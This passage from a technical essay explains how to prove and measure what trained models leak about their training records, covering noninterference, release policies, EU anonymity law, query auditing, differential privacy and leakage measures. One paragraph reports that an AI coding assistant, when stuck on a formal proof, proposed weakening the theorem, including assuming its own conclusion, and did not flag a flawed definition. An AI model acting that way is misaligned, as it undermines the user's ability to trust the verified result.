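K(old) and K(new) are the knowledge sets before and after the event, and K′(old) is the part of K(old) in which at least one more visible event would follow. The observer may therefore remove a history from the knowledge set only if the policy allows it or if the program would have produced no more visible events under that history. Because of the second exception, the theory does not account for what an observer could learn from the absence of further output. If a model hung on a certain query only when a particular person was in its training data, an observer who waited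 long enough might notice, but the model could still satisfy the condition.

The main theorem gives a way to prove this condition one step at a time. It compares the actual run with the run on every alternative input history, matching up the marked statements in the code. The actual run is "safe" if every alternative either agrees with it at the matched statements or is excluded for an acceptable reason, such as disagreeing with a value that the policy releases. Naumann proves that every safe run satisfies the security condition, but some runs that satisfy the condition are not safe. For example, a program that branches on a secret and outputs 3 in both branches reveals nothing, but it is not safe because the two outputs are at different places in the code. A method based on safety can therefore reject harmless programs.

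Naumann spent about an hour a day for three weeks getting Claude Code to write the corrected proof for Rocq to check. The result is 10,577 lines long. Claude Code developed substantial supporting theory and completed routine proofs on its own, but when it got stuck, it sometimes proposed changing the claim. After finding the counterexample about growing knowledge sets, it suggested, among other things, assuming that the program was already noninterfering, which Naumann calls "ridiculous". For the main theorem, it suggested assuming that every run of the program is safe, not just the one in question. That would have given a less useful result, and Naumann found an argument that did not need the assumption.

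Rocq can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not that they express what someone meant to prove. An earlier version of the safety condition counted a harmless kind of mismatch between two runs as a failure. The theorem was still true, but the condition was far too restrictive for programs with several visible channels. Naumann noticed this only when reviewers asked for a better explanation, and the assistant had not pointed it out. Anyone relying on a certificate for a trained model would likewise need to read the certificate's definitions, even if a computer had checked every step of the proof.

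### What a policy for training records could say

The count policy is easy to write because it permits the release of a single number. A large model learns many patterns from its training data, and nobody can list them all in advance. The strength of noninterference modulo φ depends on the choice of φ. If a developer avoided listing the patterns by letting φ(D) be the trained weights, any two datasets that agree on φ would produce the same model and, if nothing is random, the same answers. Every model would then satisfy its own policy, including one that recited patients' notes word for word.

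Even a φ that releases only a count can disclose individual records. If all four patients are positive, the count is four and R contains only 1111, so the count policy lets the observer learn every label. Whatever the count is, someone who already knows three of the labels can use it to work out the fourth. Goguen and Meseguer call inferring unauthorized information from authorized information the aggregation problem, and they exclude it from their theory. Whoever writes the policy therefore has to check what the permitted facts imply about individuals when combined with what observers may already know.

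Goguen and Meseguer recommend basing a policy on the security needs of the people who use the system. The first step is to find out what those needs are, and the next steps are to state them formally, model the system, and prove that it meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. For a hospital's model, the first step might show that doctors may learn more than outside customers, or that some patients have agreed to wider use of their records. Noninterference statements can express such differences because they name the groups involved and can depend on what has happened so far.

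A model that always gives the same answer satisfies every policy considered so far, but the people involved may also need it to reveal certain things. Chong therefore combines an upper limit on what a program may release with a lower limit on what it must release. For the upper limit, it is safest to assume that the observer reasons perfectly, but for the lower limit Chong wants a simple procedure that the intended reader could follow. In one example program, recovering the last four digits of a card number requires factoring a very large number. A perfect reasoner could do this, so the program has released the digits, but it has not made them usable by a customer, who could not do the factoring.

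### When European law treats a model as anonymous

European privacy law contains a similar policy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymous information, so a developer may want to claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. National authorities judge such claims, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates their work. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) advises them to check how likely someone is to extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and how likely someone is to obtain such data through queries, "intentionally or not". Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every one of those people, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

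This test is looser than noninterference in some ways. It allows an insignificant likelihood, which a knowledge set cannot represent. It also considers realistic attackers, including the cost and time they would need, the technology available and any other information they could get. A model that used only the number of positive patients among a million might well pass, although it violates strict noninterference.

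In other respects, the legal test requires more than a proof about queries. The EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well, so a guarantee that covers only answers would not be enough. The test also applies to every individual, so complying with the count policy would not always satisfy it. If all four patients were positive, a model could reveal everyone's diagnosis and still comply with that policy.

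The opinion leaves the decision to the authorities, case by case. It suggests that they consider how the developer selected and prepared the data, whether training used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against attacks. According to the opinion, passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If an authority cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

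The opinion tells authorities to consult the latest European guidelines on anonymity, which are under revision. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) was released as a draft for public comment until 30 October 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use. This resembles the formal definitions, in which a knowledge set belongs to a particular observer with certain prior information. But an observer's prior information can come from other people. In Chatzitheodorou's example, keeping a genetic dataset away from a patient's relatives does not stop someone else from using the relatives' genetic information to identify the patient.

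## Why checking answers one at a time is not enough

A developer could try to certify a model by checking that no possible answer discloses anything forbidden on its own. This check also rules out forbidden disclosures from a sequence of answers if the observer forgets each answer before seeing the next, which is the weakest observer that Balliu and colleagues consider. An observer with perfect recall can combine answers, and the check is then enough for some security conditions but not for others.

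### Answers computed only from permitted facts

One condition that does carry over to sequences concerns what the model uses to compute its answers. Suppose that every answer depends only on the query, the trace so far, the public data and the permitted facts φ(D). Take two datasets D and D′ with the same public data and φ(D) = φ(D′), and imagine the same observer questioning a model built from each. The two traces are identical at every length, by induction:

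- Before the first query, both traces are empty.
- If the traces are the same after n queries, the observer has seen the same things in both cases and so sends the same query next. Both models compute their answers from the same information, so the answers agree, and the traces are still the same after n + 1 queries.

The observer therefore cannot distinguish D from D′, no matter how many queries they send or how they choose them. The earlier argument about the model that used only the number of positive patients is a special case of this one.

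The induction still works if the model uses random numbers, provided it draws them independently of the protected records. For any fixed outcome of the random draws, the induction gives the same trace for D and D′. Each outcome is equally probable under both datasets, so each trace is also equally probable under both. This holds even if the model reuses the same random numbers in every answer.

This condition is about how the model works, so a tester who sees only its answers cannot confirm it. Conditions on the answers are easier to test, but many of them fail for sequences of answers.

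### Two harmless answers that disclose two labels

Suppose that the hospital with four patients adopts the rule that no patient's label may become known. The true labels are still 1, 0, 1, 0. Considered separately, the answers to queries A and B each leave eight datasets:

- A = 1 leaves 0110, 0111, 1010, 1011, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111.
- B = 0 leaves 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011, 0100, 0110, 1000 and 1010.

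In each list, every patient is positive in some datasets and negative in others, so each answer alone satisfies the rule. But only 0110 and 1010 appear in both lists, so the two answers together disclose the labels of patients 3 and 4.

When nothing is random, the knowledge set after several answers is the intersection of the sets that each answer would leave on its own. The rule requires at least one dataset with patient 3 negative to remain, but it does not specify which one. Of these datasets, A = 1 leaves 1100 and 1101, while B = 0 leaves 0000, 0001, 0100 and 1000. Each answer satisfies the rule on its own, but no dataset with patient 3 negative remains after both.

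The inclusion test R ⊆ K avoids this problem because it specifies exactly which datasets must remain. If R lies inside both K₁ and K₂, it lies inside their intersection. So for a deterministic model and a fixed set of permitted facts, checking each possible answer separately against R is enough. But the test is much stricter, and under the count policy, query A failed it on its own.

Counting the bits from each answer separately can also give the wrong total. A = 1 and B = 0 would each provide 1 bit separately, but together they provide 3. Averaged over all 16 datasets, the two answers together provide about 1.81 bits, less than the sum of their separate averages. For a deterministic model, the average total can never exceed that sum, but it can if the answers share randomness.

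### Answers that share a random number

The exclusive-or of two bits, written s ⊕ r, is 0 if the bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose a model holds a secret bit s and a bit r that the training program chose once by a fair coin flip. One query returns s ⊕ r and another returns r.

| Secret bit s | Random bit r | Answer to one query: s ⊕ r | Answer to the other: r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
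| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever the secret s is, each answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so seeing only one answer doesn't change the probability an observer should assign to each value of s. With both answers, the observer can determine s, which is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't.

A condition on single answers requires, for each query and each possible answer a,

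Pr[answer = a | D] = Pr[answer = a | D′],

where D and D′ agree on everything the observer is allowed to learn. A condition on the joint distribution requires, for every way of choosing queries and every trace τ,

Pr[trace = τ | D] = Pr[trace = τ | D′].

The exclusive-or model satisfies only the condition on single answers. The pair of answers 0, 0 has probability ½ if s is 0 and probability zero if s is 1.

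Checking single answers would be enough if the model used fresh, independent random numbers each time and kept no memory of earlier queries. The probability of a trace would then be a product,

Pr[trace = τ | D] = Pr[a₁ | q₁, D] × … × Pr[aₙ | qₙ, D],

and replacing D with D′ would leave every factor unchanged. But a model trained once cannot have fresh training randomness for each query. The order in which training visited the examples, for instance, has a lasting effect on the weights, and so potentially on every answer.

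Wutschitz and colleagues define noninterference for one query at a time. For a group of users U, they write D_U for the records that every member may see. If D_U = D′_U, models trained on the two datasets must give the same distribution of outputs for any query, with the randomness coming from training. A model whose weights were the two numbers s ⊕ r and r could satisfy this definition and still reveal s in two queries. The personalized models they propose do not have this weakness. Each is trained only on records in D_U, so the induction covers any sequence of queries. The definition would cover sequences too if it compared the distributions of whole traces.

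The exclusive-or model is contrived, but reusing noise is an easy mistake to make. Suppose a hospital picks one random number between −50 and 50 and adds it to every statistic it publishes, including the number of positive patients and the number of positive patients other than patient 1. Either figure alone reveals very little about patient 1, but subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise and shows whether patient 1 is positive. Adding fresh noise to each statistic would prevent this, but an observer could then ask the same question many times and average out the noise. A later section covers the budgets that limit such repetition.

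### Secure systems that leak when connected

Security researchers encountered the same kind of cancellation when they tried to build secure networks from secure parts. The standard reference is McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, explain the problem with two small systems in their report *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (1996). Their condition for security is that whatever an ordinary user sees must be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs. This condition resembles the requirement that every dataset stay possible.

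System A receives secret messages and may send secret messages of its own at any time. At some point it sends "stop", then tells the user whether the total number of secret messages it sent and received before "stop" was odd or even. The user learns nothing about the incoming messages, because A might have sent one more message of its own, which would have changed odd to even. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it. Each system is secure on its own.

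A and B can be connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A sends "stop" to B. A message between them adds one to both counts, so any difference between the counts must come from outside messages. If A reports "odd" and B reports "even", the user knows that at least one secret message arrived from outside. Like the random bit r, the unpredictable number of internal messages hides each count separately but cancels out when the user compares the two counts. Brackin and colleagues add that connecting several slightly leaky systems can produce a very leaky one.

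McCullough's solution was a stricter condition called restrictiveness, which forbids secret inputs from changing the part of a system's state that affects what ordinary users will see later. System B violates it, because a secret message followed by "stop" has a different effect from "stop" alone. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness as a property that survives when systems are connected. The proof in Brackin and colleagues resembles the induction for permitted facts. It shows that if two states agree on their public part, the same public input leads to the same public outputs, and the public parts still agree afterwards. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same condition, so the failure in the example depends on the systems being unpredictable.

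The way the systems are connected also matters. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that possibilistic security properties generally still hold when systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the next, but generally do not when feedback lets a system's output affect its own later input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are composed without feedback, and gave a method of composition that preserves it with feedback.

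These theorems do not apply to the exclusive-or model, because its two answers share a hidden random bit and so are not like the outputs of two separate systems. Adaptive queries are a harmless kind of feedback if the answers use only permitted facts, because the observer can send back only what they already know. But two models that exchanged confidential notes through a shared database would be more like systems A and B, and a separate proof for each model might not cover the pair.

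McLean also points out that a possibilistic property can fail when someone removes some of a system's possible behaviors. For example, a system that might output anything reveals nothing about a secret until it is restricted to the runs in which its output repeats that secret. For the same reason, a proof that every dataset stays possible when a language model picks its words at random may not apply once a developer sets the model to always pick the most probable word.

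Software tools that check noninterference have a related limitation. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two programs can each satisfy the condition that practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce, yet form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

### Users who pool their answers

The exclusive-or model shows the effect of pooling even more clearly than the case of the three people who combined their answers from the four-patient model. If one user receives s ⊕ r and another receives r, neither learns anything about the secret s alone, but together they can compute it. Even a proof that no account leaks anything on its own therefore does not cover users who share their answers.

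A group that pools its answers has one combined trace, so a certificate covers the group if it covers all traces across all accounts. When every user has permission to learn the same facts, the induction for permitted facts provides this coverage. When permissions differ, the combined answers may reveal something that nobody has permission to know. For example, one doctor might be allowed to learn how many of patients 1, 2 and 3 are positive, and another how many of patients 1, 2, 3 and 4 are positive. Subtracting the first count from the second gives them patient 4's label.

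In the scheme of Wutschitz and colleagues, an answer shown to two users together may draw only on documents that both are allowed to read. But the users can also ask separately and share their answers, which together may draw on any document that either is allowed to read. If each user's model has been trained only on documents that user is allowed to read, they learn no more by sharing answers than by sharing the documents themselves, which no model could prevent.

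A similar problem arises when a developer restricts what a model can do for each user. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) describes a system that serves all users from one set of weights but reduces the capacity of different parts of the network for different users, for instance to withhold knowledge about dangerous biology. The paper proves that a guarantee for a group does not follow from guarantees for its members. The group can send each question to whichever member has the best access, so on every topic it does at least as well as its best member for that topic.

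They therefore require the safeguard to hold for the most restricted setting that still includes everything any member can use. In three of the combinations they examined, this setting was the unrestricted model, because the members' restrictions applied to different parts of the network. The requirement is cautious because passing questions around only gives the group its best member's performance, which may be worse than the unrestricted model's. For training records, however, a group can do better than its best member, as the example of the four patients shows.

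### Refusals that reveal the answer

A system could check each new answer together with all the earlier ones and refuse if the combination would break the rule. Database researchers call this query auditing. In the four-patient example, the system answers 1 to query A. The true answer to query B is 0, which would disclose the labels of patients 3 and 4, so the system refuses.

An observer who knows the rule can learn the same two labels from the refusal. If the true answer had been 1, six datasets would have remained possible, with every patient positive in some and negative in others, so the system would have answered. The observer can therefore conclude that the answer was 0.

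*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives a similar example with numbers. A user learns that three secret numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest, but the system refuses to answer. If the largest were more than 5, the user could not tell which of the three it was or work out any individual number. The system has a reason to refuse only if the largest is exactly 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

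*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) traces the difficulty to the difference between offline and online auditing. An offline auditor checks whether a finished list of queries and true answers has already disclosed too much. An online auditor has to decide whether to answer each query as it arrives, and the user also sees its refusals, so a method that is correct offline may fail online.

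Simulatable auditing prevents refusals from revealing information about the secret data. The auditor must decide whether to refuse using only the new query and the earlier queries and answers, without looking at the data. The user could make the same calculation and predict the refusal, so the refusal doesn't rule out any dataset that was possible before it.

After A = 1, a simulatable auditor for the four patients would consider all eight remaining datasets. Two of them would give a disclosing answer to query B, so the auditor would refuse B in every case, even though the answer would be harmless for the other six. It would also refuse query C, because an answer of 0 would disclose two labels, although the true answer is 1 and would disclose none at this point. Once the auditor has allowed one query, it has to refuse every query that depends on a different set of three patients.

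Even this restrictive rule only prevents a user from becoming certain. After A = 1, patient 1 is positive in six of the eight remaining datasets. If all 16 datasets were equally likely at the start, the rule allows the probability that patient 1 is positive to rise from 50% to 75%.

Another approach is to work out what each refusal reveals and include this in later checks. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) develops this approach for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics. In the example of the four patients, the system would have to work out what refusing query B reveals before refusing it, because that refusal alone gives away two labels.

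A language model's safety filter can have the same flaw. If the filter blocks any output that matches a training record, a user can guess a clinical note and ask the model to repeat it. The model will repeat a made-up note, so when a note is blocked, the user learns that it is in the training data. A filter that blocked everything resembling a clinical note about a named person, without checking the training data, would avoid this, but it would also block many harmless texts.

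### What query limits can repair

Companies often limit how many queries a customer may send in an hour or a day. This slows an observer down, which matters for attacks that need thousands of answers, but it does not cap the length of the trace. An observer of the four-patient model who was limited to one query a day would know two labels on the second day.

A lifetime limit on the number of answers per account would stop a lone observer with one account from combining answers, but for both the four-patient model and the exclusive-or model, the limit would have to be one answer. Users who pool their answers would get around the limit, as would one person with two accounts.

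A lifetime limit across all accounts covers users who pool their answers, but one customer could use up everyone's allowance, and a limit of one or two answers would make the model useless. A larger limit protects the training records only if someone has proved how much that many answers can reveal. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, for example, proved a bound for a million noisy answers. A developer relying on it would have to count the queries from all customers who might share answers, and stop answering or prove a new bound when the total reached a million.

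Query limits don't stop refusals from leaking information, since a single refusal can disclose a label. Refusals caused by the limit itself reveal nothing about the training records if they depend only on how many queries people have sent. But if the system cut off customers whose queries came close to a protected record, those customers could infer that they had found one.

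## Measuring knowledge when answers are random

Noise can make the knowledge set useless as a measure of what an observer has learned. Suppose the four-patient model computes each answer as before, then flips it with probability 1/4, independently each time. Any list of answers can now come from any dataset, so all 16 datasets stay possible after any number of queries, and the observer learns nothing by the possibilistic definitions.

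But suppose the observer sends query A ten times and gets eight 1s and two 0s. If most of patients 1, 2 and 3 are positive, each 1 had probability 3/4 and each 0 had probability 1/4. If most are negative, these probabilities are the other way round. The answers are therefore more likely in the first case by a factor of

(3/4)⁸(1/4)² ÷ (1/4)⁸(3/4)² = 3⁶ = 729.

If all 16 datasets were equally likely at the start, the odds that the majority label is 1 have risen from even to 729 to 1. The probability that patient 1 is positive has risen from 50% to just under 75%, almost as much as one answer without noise would have raised it. By repeating queries B and C as well, the observer could become as sure as they liked of the three answers the model would give without noise. When the labels are 1, 0, 1, 0, those answers reveal all four labels.

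Halpern and O'Neill give a similar example. Bob types one of n words, and the system shows it to Alice, except that with a small probability ε a cosmic ray strikes and she sees a random word instead. Alice can never rule out any word. But if there are 1,000 equally likely words and a 1% chance of a cosmic ray, the probability she gives to the word on her screen rises from 0.1% to 99%.

Release policies also ignore probabilities. Chudnov and Naumann's survey program uses two random bits to protect each respondent. If the first bit is 1, the program publishes the true response, and otherwise it publishes the second bit. With fair coins, the published response is true three quarters of the time. The policy lets an observer learn a response whenever the first bit is 1, so if a faulty random source always produced 1s, the program would publish every true response without breaking the policy. Naumann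 accepts that such a policy needs a quantitative justification, for example in terms of differential privacy.

### Conditions that mention probabilities

The condition on joint distributions in the previous section avoids this problem, because it requires each trace to have the same probability under any two datasets that the policy doesn't let the observer distinguish. Gray studied such conditions in the early 1990s, and Gray and Syverson later developed one called probabilistic noninterference. The noisy model fails the condition under a policy that releases nothing, because it answers 1 to query A with probability 3/4 if the labels are 1010 and 1/4 if they are 0000.

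Epistemic logic can express this too, once it has formulas about probability. Halpern and O'Neill use formulas such as Pr(x₁ = 1) = ½, which is true at a point if the observer, given the trace so far, assigns probability ½ to patient 1 being positive. They prove that secrecy holds exactly when the observer's probability for each fact about the secret stays constant. For patient 1's label, that means

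G(Pr(x₁ = 1) = ½).

A looser policy could replace this with G(Pr(x₁ = 1) ≤ 0.8), which the noisy model would violate for some datasets after enough queries.

These formulas need a prior, which is a starting probability for each dataset, and different observers may have different priors. Halpern and O'Neill point out that often nobody knows the right one. They separate the unknown initial choice, which gets no probability, from the random steps that follow it. For a trained model, the initial choice is the dataset, and the random steps are those in training and answering. The condition on joint distributions involves only the random steps. If it holds, then by Bayes' rule the trace leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged for any prior over the datasets that the policy doesn't let them distinguish.

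### Differential privacy as a limit on changing odds

A model that satisfies probabilistic noninterference can't learn from protected records, except for facts that the policy releases. Differential privacy relaxes the condition by letting each record have a small effect. Two datasets are neighbors if they differ in one record. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbors D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

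Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is zero or positive. Smaller values of ε give more protection. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. M can include both training and answering, and its output is then the whole trace.

To see what this means for an observer, suppose they know every record except one and are trying to decide between D and D′. Bayes' rule gives

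Pr[D | τ] / Pr[D′ | τ] = (Pr[D] / Pr[D′]) × (Pr[τ | D] / Pr[τ | D′]).

The left side is the odds after seeing the trace, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction is at most e^ε, so the trace can multiply the odds by at most that much. The observer's strategy for choosing queries cancels out of the last fraction because each choice depends only on earlier parts of the trace, which are the same in the numerator and denominator.

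If ε = 1 and the odds start even, they can rise to at most e to 1, a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 73%. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure as the limit on any attempt to tell whether a record was in the data. In the noisy four-patient model, changing one label can change the majority, which changes the probability of an answer by a factor of 3. One answer to query A therefore has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Ten answers that all agreed could change the odds by a factor of up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A later section covers how developers budget for many answers.

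How far an observer's probability can rise also depends on where it starts. With ε = 1, a probability of 1% can rise to at most 2.7%. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) derives the largest possible rise in percentage points. For ε = 1 it is about 24 points, from 38% to 62%. This result addresses the criticism that differential privacy limits only relative changes in risk, when people care more about absolute ones.

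Many practical methods satisfy a weaker definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. Even a small δ can permit serious disclosures. Suppose a system publishes each patient's full record with probability one in a million and otherwise publishes nothing about that patient. It satisfies the weaker definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to one in a million, but with a million patients, it exposes one on average. Kasiviswanathan and Smith, in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), found that the guarantee is meaningful if δ is smaller than about ε²/n, where n is the number of records. For a million records and ε = 0.1, that limit is one in 100 million.

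Kazan and colleagues explain that under the weaker definition, the limit on the odds may fail with probability greater than δ. It is therefore wrong to call this definition ordinary differential privacy that fails with probability δ, as people sometimes do. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, give a formula for how often the limit may fail. If ε = 1 and δ is one in a million, the odds change by more than a factor of about 3 with probability at most 14 in a million. They also simulated one common method, which adds noise from a bell curve, and found that their limits on an observer's belief failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allowed.

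The same value of ε can give very different protection to a record's presence and to its content. Swanberg and colleagues prove that if an observer's guess would have succeeded with probability p without the model, it succeeds with probability at most

p·e^ε / (1 − p + p·e^ε)

after they see the output. With ε = 10, an observer who thinks a record is equally likely to be in or out of the data could become 99.995% sure. If they were trying to guess a random six-digit number in the record, their chance would still be at most 2.2%. But if they knew that the number was one of 365 equally likely birthdays, the limit would be 98%. A record's owner therefore needs to know what an observer could already guess, as well as ε.

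### Zero epsilon and the ownership of records

If ε = 0, then e^ε = 1, so each output must have the same probability under any two neighboring datasets. By the earlier argument about changing one record at a time, each output must then have the same probability under all datasets. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) observe in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that this case is identical to noninterference.

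This holds when every record is secret from every observer. It is more complicated when some users may read some records, because differential privacy groups records by who contributed them, while the noninterference condition of Wutschitz and colleagues depends on who may read them. They call the two conditions equivalent at ε = 0 and δ = 0, assuming each user can read the data they contributed.

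Suppose that nobody else's contributions can affect the answers that a user called Bob receives. If Bob is allowed to read everything he contributed, then everything he is not allowed to read came from someone else, so his answers satisfy noninterference. If he is not allowed to read some of his own contributions, his answers might violate noninterference. For example, they might depend on a confidential reference that he wrote but is no longer allowed to open. Conversely, answers that satisfy noninterference can still depend on other people's contributions, such as a document that Alice contributed and shared with Bob. The two conditions are equivalent only if each person is allowed to read their own contributions and nobody else's.

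### Average and worst-case measures of leakage

Differential privacy limits leakage in the worst case over datasets, records and outputs. Other measures of leakage average over some of these, and they can rank two models differently by how much they leak.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which a trace reduces an observer's uncertainty. It is 2.55 bits for the three answers of the noiseless four-patient model, as calculated earlier. Min-entropy leakage instead measures how much a trace helps an observer who has one chance to guess the whole secret. It is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the trace raises their average chance of success. The same three answers raise the chance of guessing all four labels from 1/16 to 1/2, a factor of 8, so the min-entropy leakage is 3 bits.

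*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives an example, credited to Smith, in which the two measures disagree. In a version with 64 patients, each patient has a secret label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An all-or-nothing model reveals every label if the last three labels are all 0, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise gives a fixed reply. A nine-label model always reveals the labels of patients 1 to 9 and nothing else.

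| Measure | All-or-nothing model | Nine-label model |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing all 64 labels | Slightly over 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing patient 1's label | 56.25% | 100% |
| Chance of guessing patient 60's label | 56.25% | 50% |

The nine-label model leaks slightly more as measured by mutual information, but the all-or-nothing model leaks far more as measured by min-entropy leakage, because it often reveals the entire dataset. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate about the merits of the two measures. Neither total helps an individual patient much, since patient 1 would prefer the all-or-nothing model and patient 60 would prefer the nine-label model.

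*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced a more flexible measure called g-leakage. The analyst chooses a gain function g, which sets how much each guess is worth to the observer. A guess might have value if it is partly right, close, or right within several tries. If only patient 1's label counts, the all-or-nothing model leaks 0.17 bits and the nine-label model leaks 1 bit. This measure is useful to patient 1, but the analyst has to know what the observer wants.

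Maximal leakage removes that requirement. Issa and colleagues consider every property of the secret that an observer might want to guess and take the largest factor by which the output raises the chance of guessing it correctly. One noisy answer to query A has a maximal leakage of about 0.58 bits, so it makes a correct guess about any property of the four patients at most 1.5 times as likely on average. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, so when it is low, mutual information is low too.

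Maximal leakage is still an average over outputs, which suits a designer who can accept a small chance of a serious leak. In the system that publishes each patient's record with probability one in a million, the maximal leakage about one patient's label is about 1.4 millionths of a bit. That reflects the small risk each patient faces beforehand, but not how much is revealed about a patient whose record the system publishes. The system fails differential privacy with δ = 0 for every value of ε.

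Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, study how much private training, which adds noise while a model learns, leaks about a single record. They put an upper bound on the mutual information between that record and everything visible during training, for an observer who already knows all the other records, and use it to calculate a minimum average error for any attempt to reconstruct the record. On several image datasets, this minimum was useful even for ε above 10, which practitioners usually consider weak protection. Because it is an average over the kinds of records that might be in the data, the error for a particular person's photograph may be lower. The calculation also assumes that the records are independent.

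### Whether a population fact is a fact about a person

Suppose a model trained on a million records reveals that 90% of people with a certain symptom have a certain disease. An observer who knows that Ann has the symptom raises their estimate of the chance that she has the disease from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81. Yet the model may be differentially private with ε = 0.1, which limits the factor to about 1.1. Both can be true because the limit was derived for an observer who knew all the other records, and so already knew the pattern.

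Researchers disagree about whether the observer has learned something about Ann that a private system should have hidden. In one of the two lines of research that Tschantz and colleagues describe, a system protects people only if its outputs reveal nothing sensitive about them. Ann has some reason to agree, since an insurer could raise her premium whether its inference about her came from her record or from other people's.

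The inventors of differential privacy reply that nobody can prevent such inferences without suppressing useful findings. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a study that finds that smoking causes lung cancer. The finding changes what people believe about every smoker, including those who took no part in the study. Differential privacy aims to ensure that taking part makes little difference. Tschantz and colleagues relate this to a distinction by McSherry, one of the inventors, between "secrets about you" and "secrets from you". Differential privacy protects only the second kind, which come from your data.

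We can make this idea precise by comparing an observer's beliefs after seeing the output with what they would have believed if the system had run without Ann's record, rather than with their earlier beliefs. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) attributes the idea to Dwork and McSherry: an observer "draws the same conclusions whether or not my data is included". It proves that the observer's probability for any statement differs between the two cases by at most e^ε − 1, whatever they knew beforehand. For ε = 0.1, that is about 10.5 percentage points. For ε = 1, the formula gives about 1.72, which imposes no limit because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

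The two comparisons agree when the observer already knows every other record. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that such an observer would learn nothing from an output computed without Ann's record, so their beliefs after seeing it would be the same as before.

The comparison with and without a training record is the more useful one for deciding whether a model has disclosed that record. Ronaghi and colleagues applied a similar idea when they compared matched groups of patients inside and outside the training data. But this comparison offers little protection to a hospital that wants to hide what share of its patients have a disease, because a differentially private model trained on many records can reveal that share quite accurately. The hospital would need a release policy that forbids disclosing the share.

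### Correlated and duplicated records

Tschantz and colleagues consider Ada and her son Byron, who take part in a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Because the disease runs in families, Byron's record contains evidence about Ada. The survey limits the effect of each record to a factor of e^ε, but an observer who wants to know Ada's status gets evidence from both records.

In the extreme case, the two records are copies, and the observer's odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). With ε = 1 and even odds at the start, the probability can rise to 88%, compared with 73% for one record. With ten copies of the same fact, it can reach 99.995%. This matters for language models because the same passage may appear in many documents, and the model can learn it from each copy.

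An observer can learn about one record from another even when the two aren't perfectly correlated. *Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two secret binary records that have different values 98% of the time. A system adds noise to each record and publishes both results. Each result alone can change the observer's odds for its own record by a factor of at most 2.57, which is within the system's limit of e (about 2.72). But the second result is also evidence about the first record, and together the two results can change the odds for the first record by a factor of 6.33, which would raise a probability of 50% to 86%.

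Researchers agree on the mathematics of such cases but not on how to describe it. Swanberg and colleagues write that differential privacy fundamentally requires independence and that the guarantee "inherently breaks down" without it. Tschantz and colleagues argue that the definition does not assume independence. In their view, differential privacy limits the causal effect of a record. If someone changed Ada's entry in the database and left Byron's alone, the probability of any output would change by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely the two are related. This limit does not guarantee that an observer can learn little about Ada's health.

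Both sides can therefore accept a certificate that limits the effect of one record and makes no claim about what an observer can infer. For someone whose diagnosis appears in several records, though, the claim about inference is often the important one. Some researchers have defended it by assuming an observer who knows all the other records, but that observer is not always the hardest to protect against. If Ada's record is a copy of Byron's, an observer who knows Byron's already knows Ada's and learns nothing new, while an observer who knows neither can learn from both.

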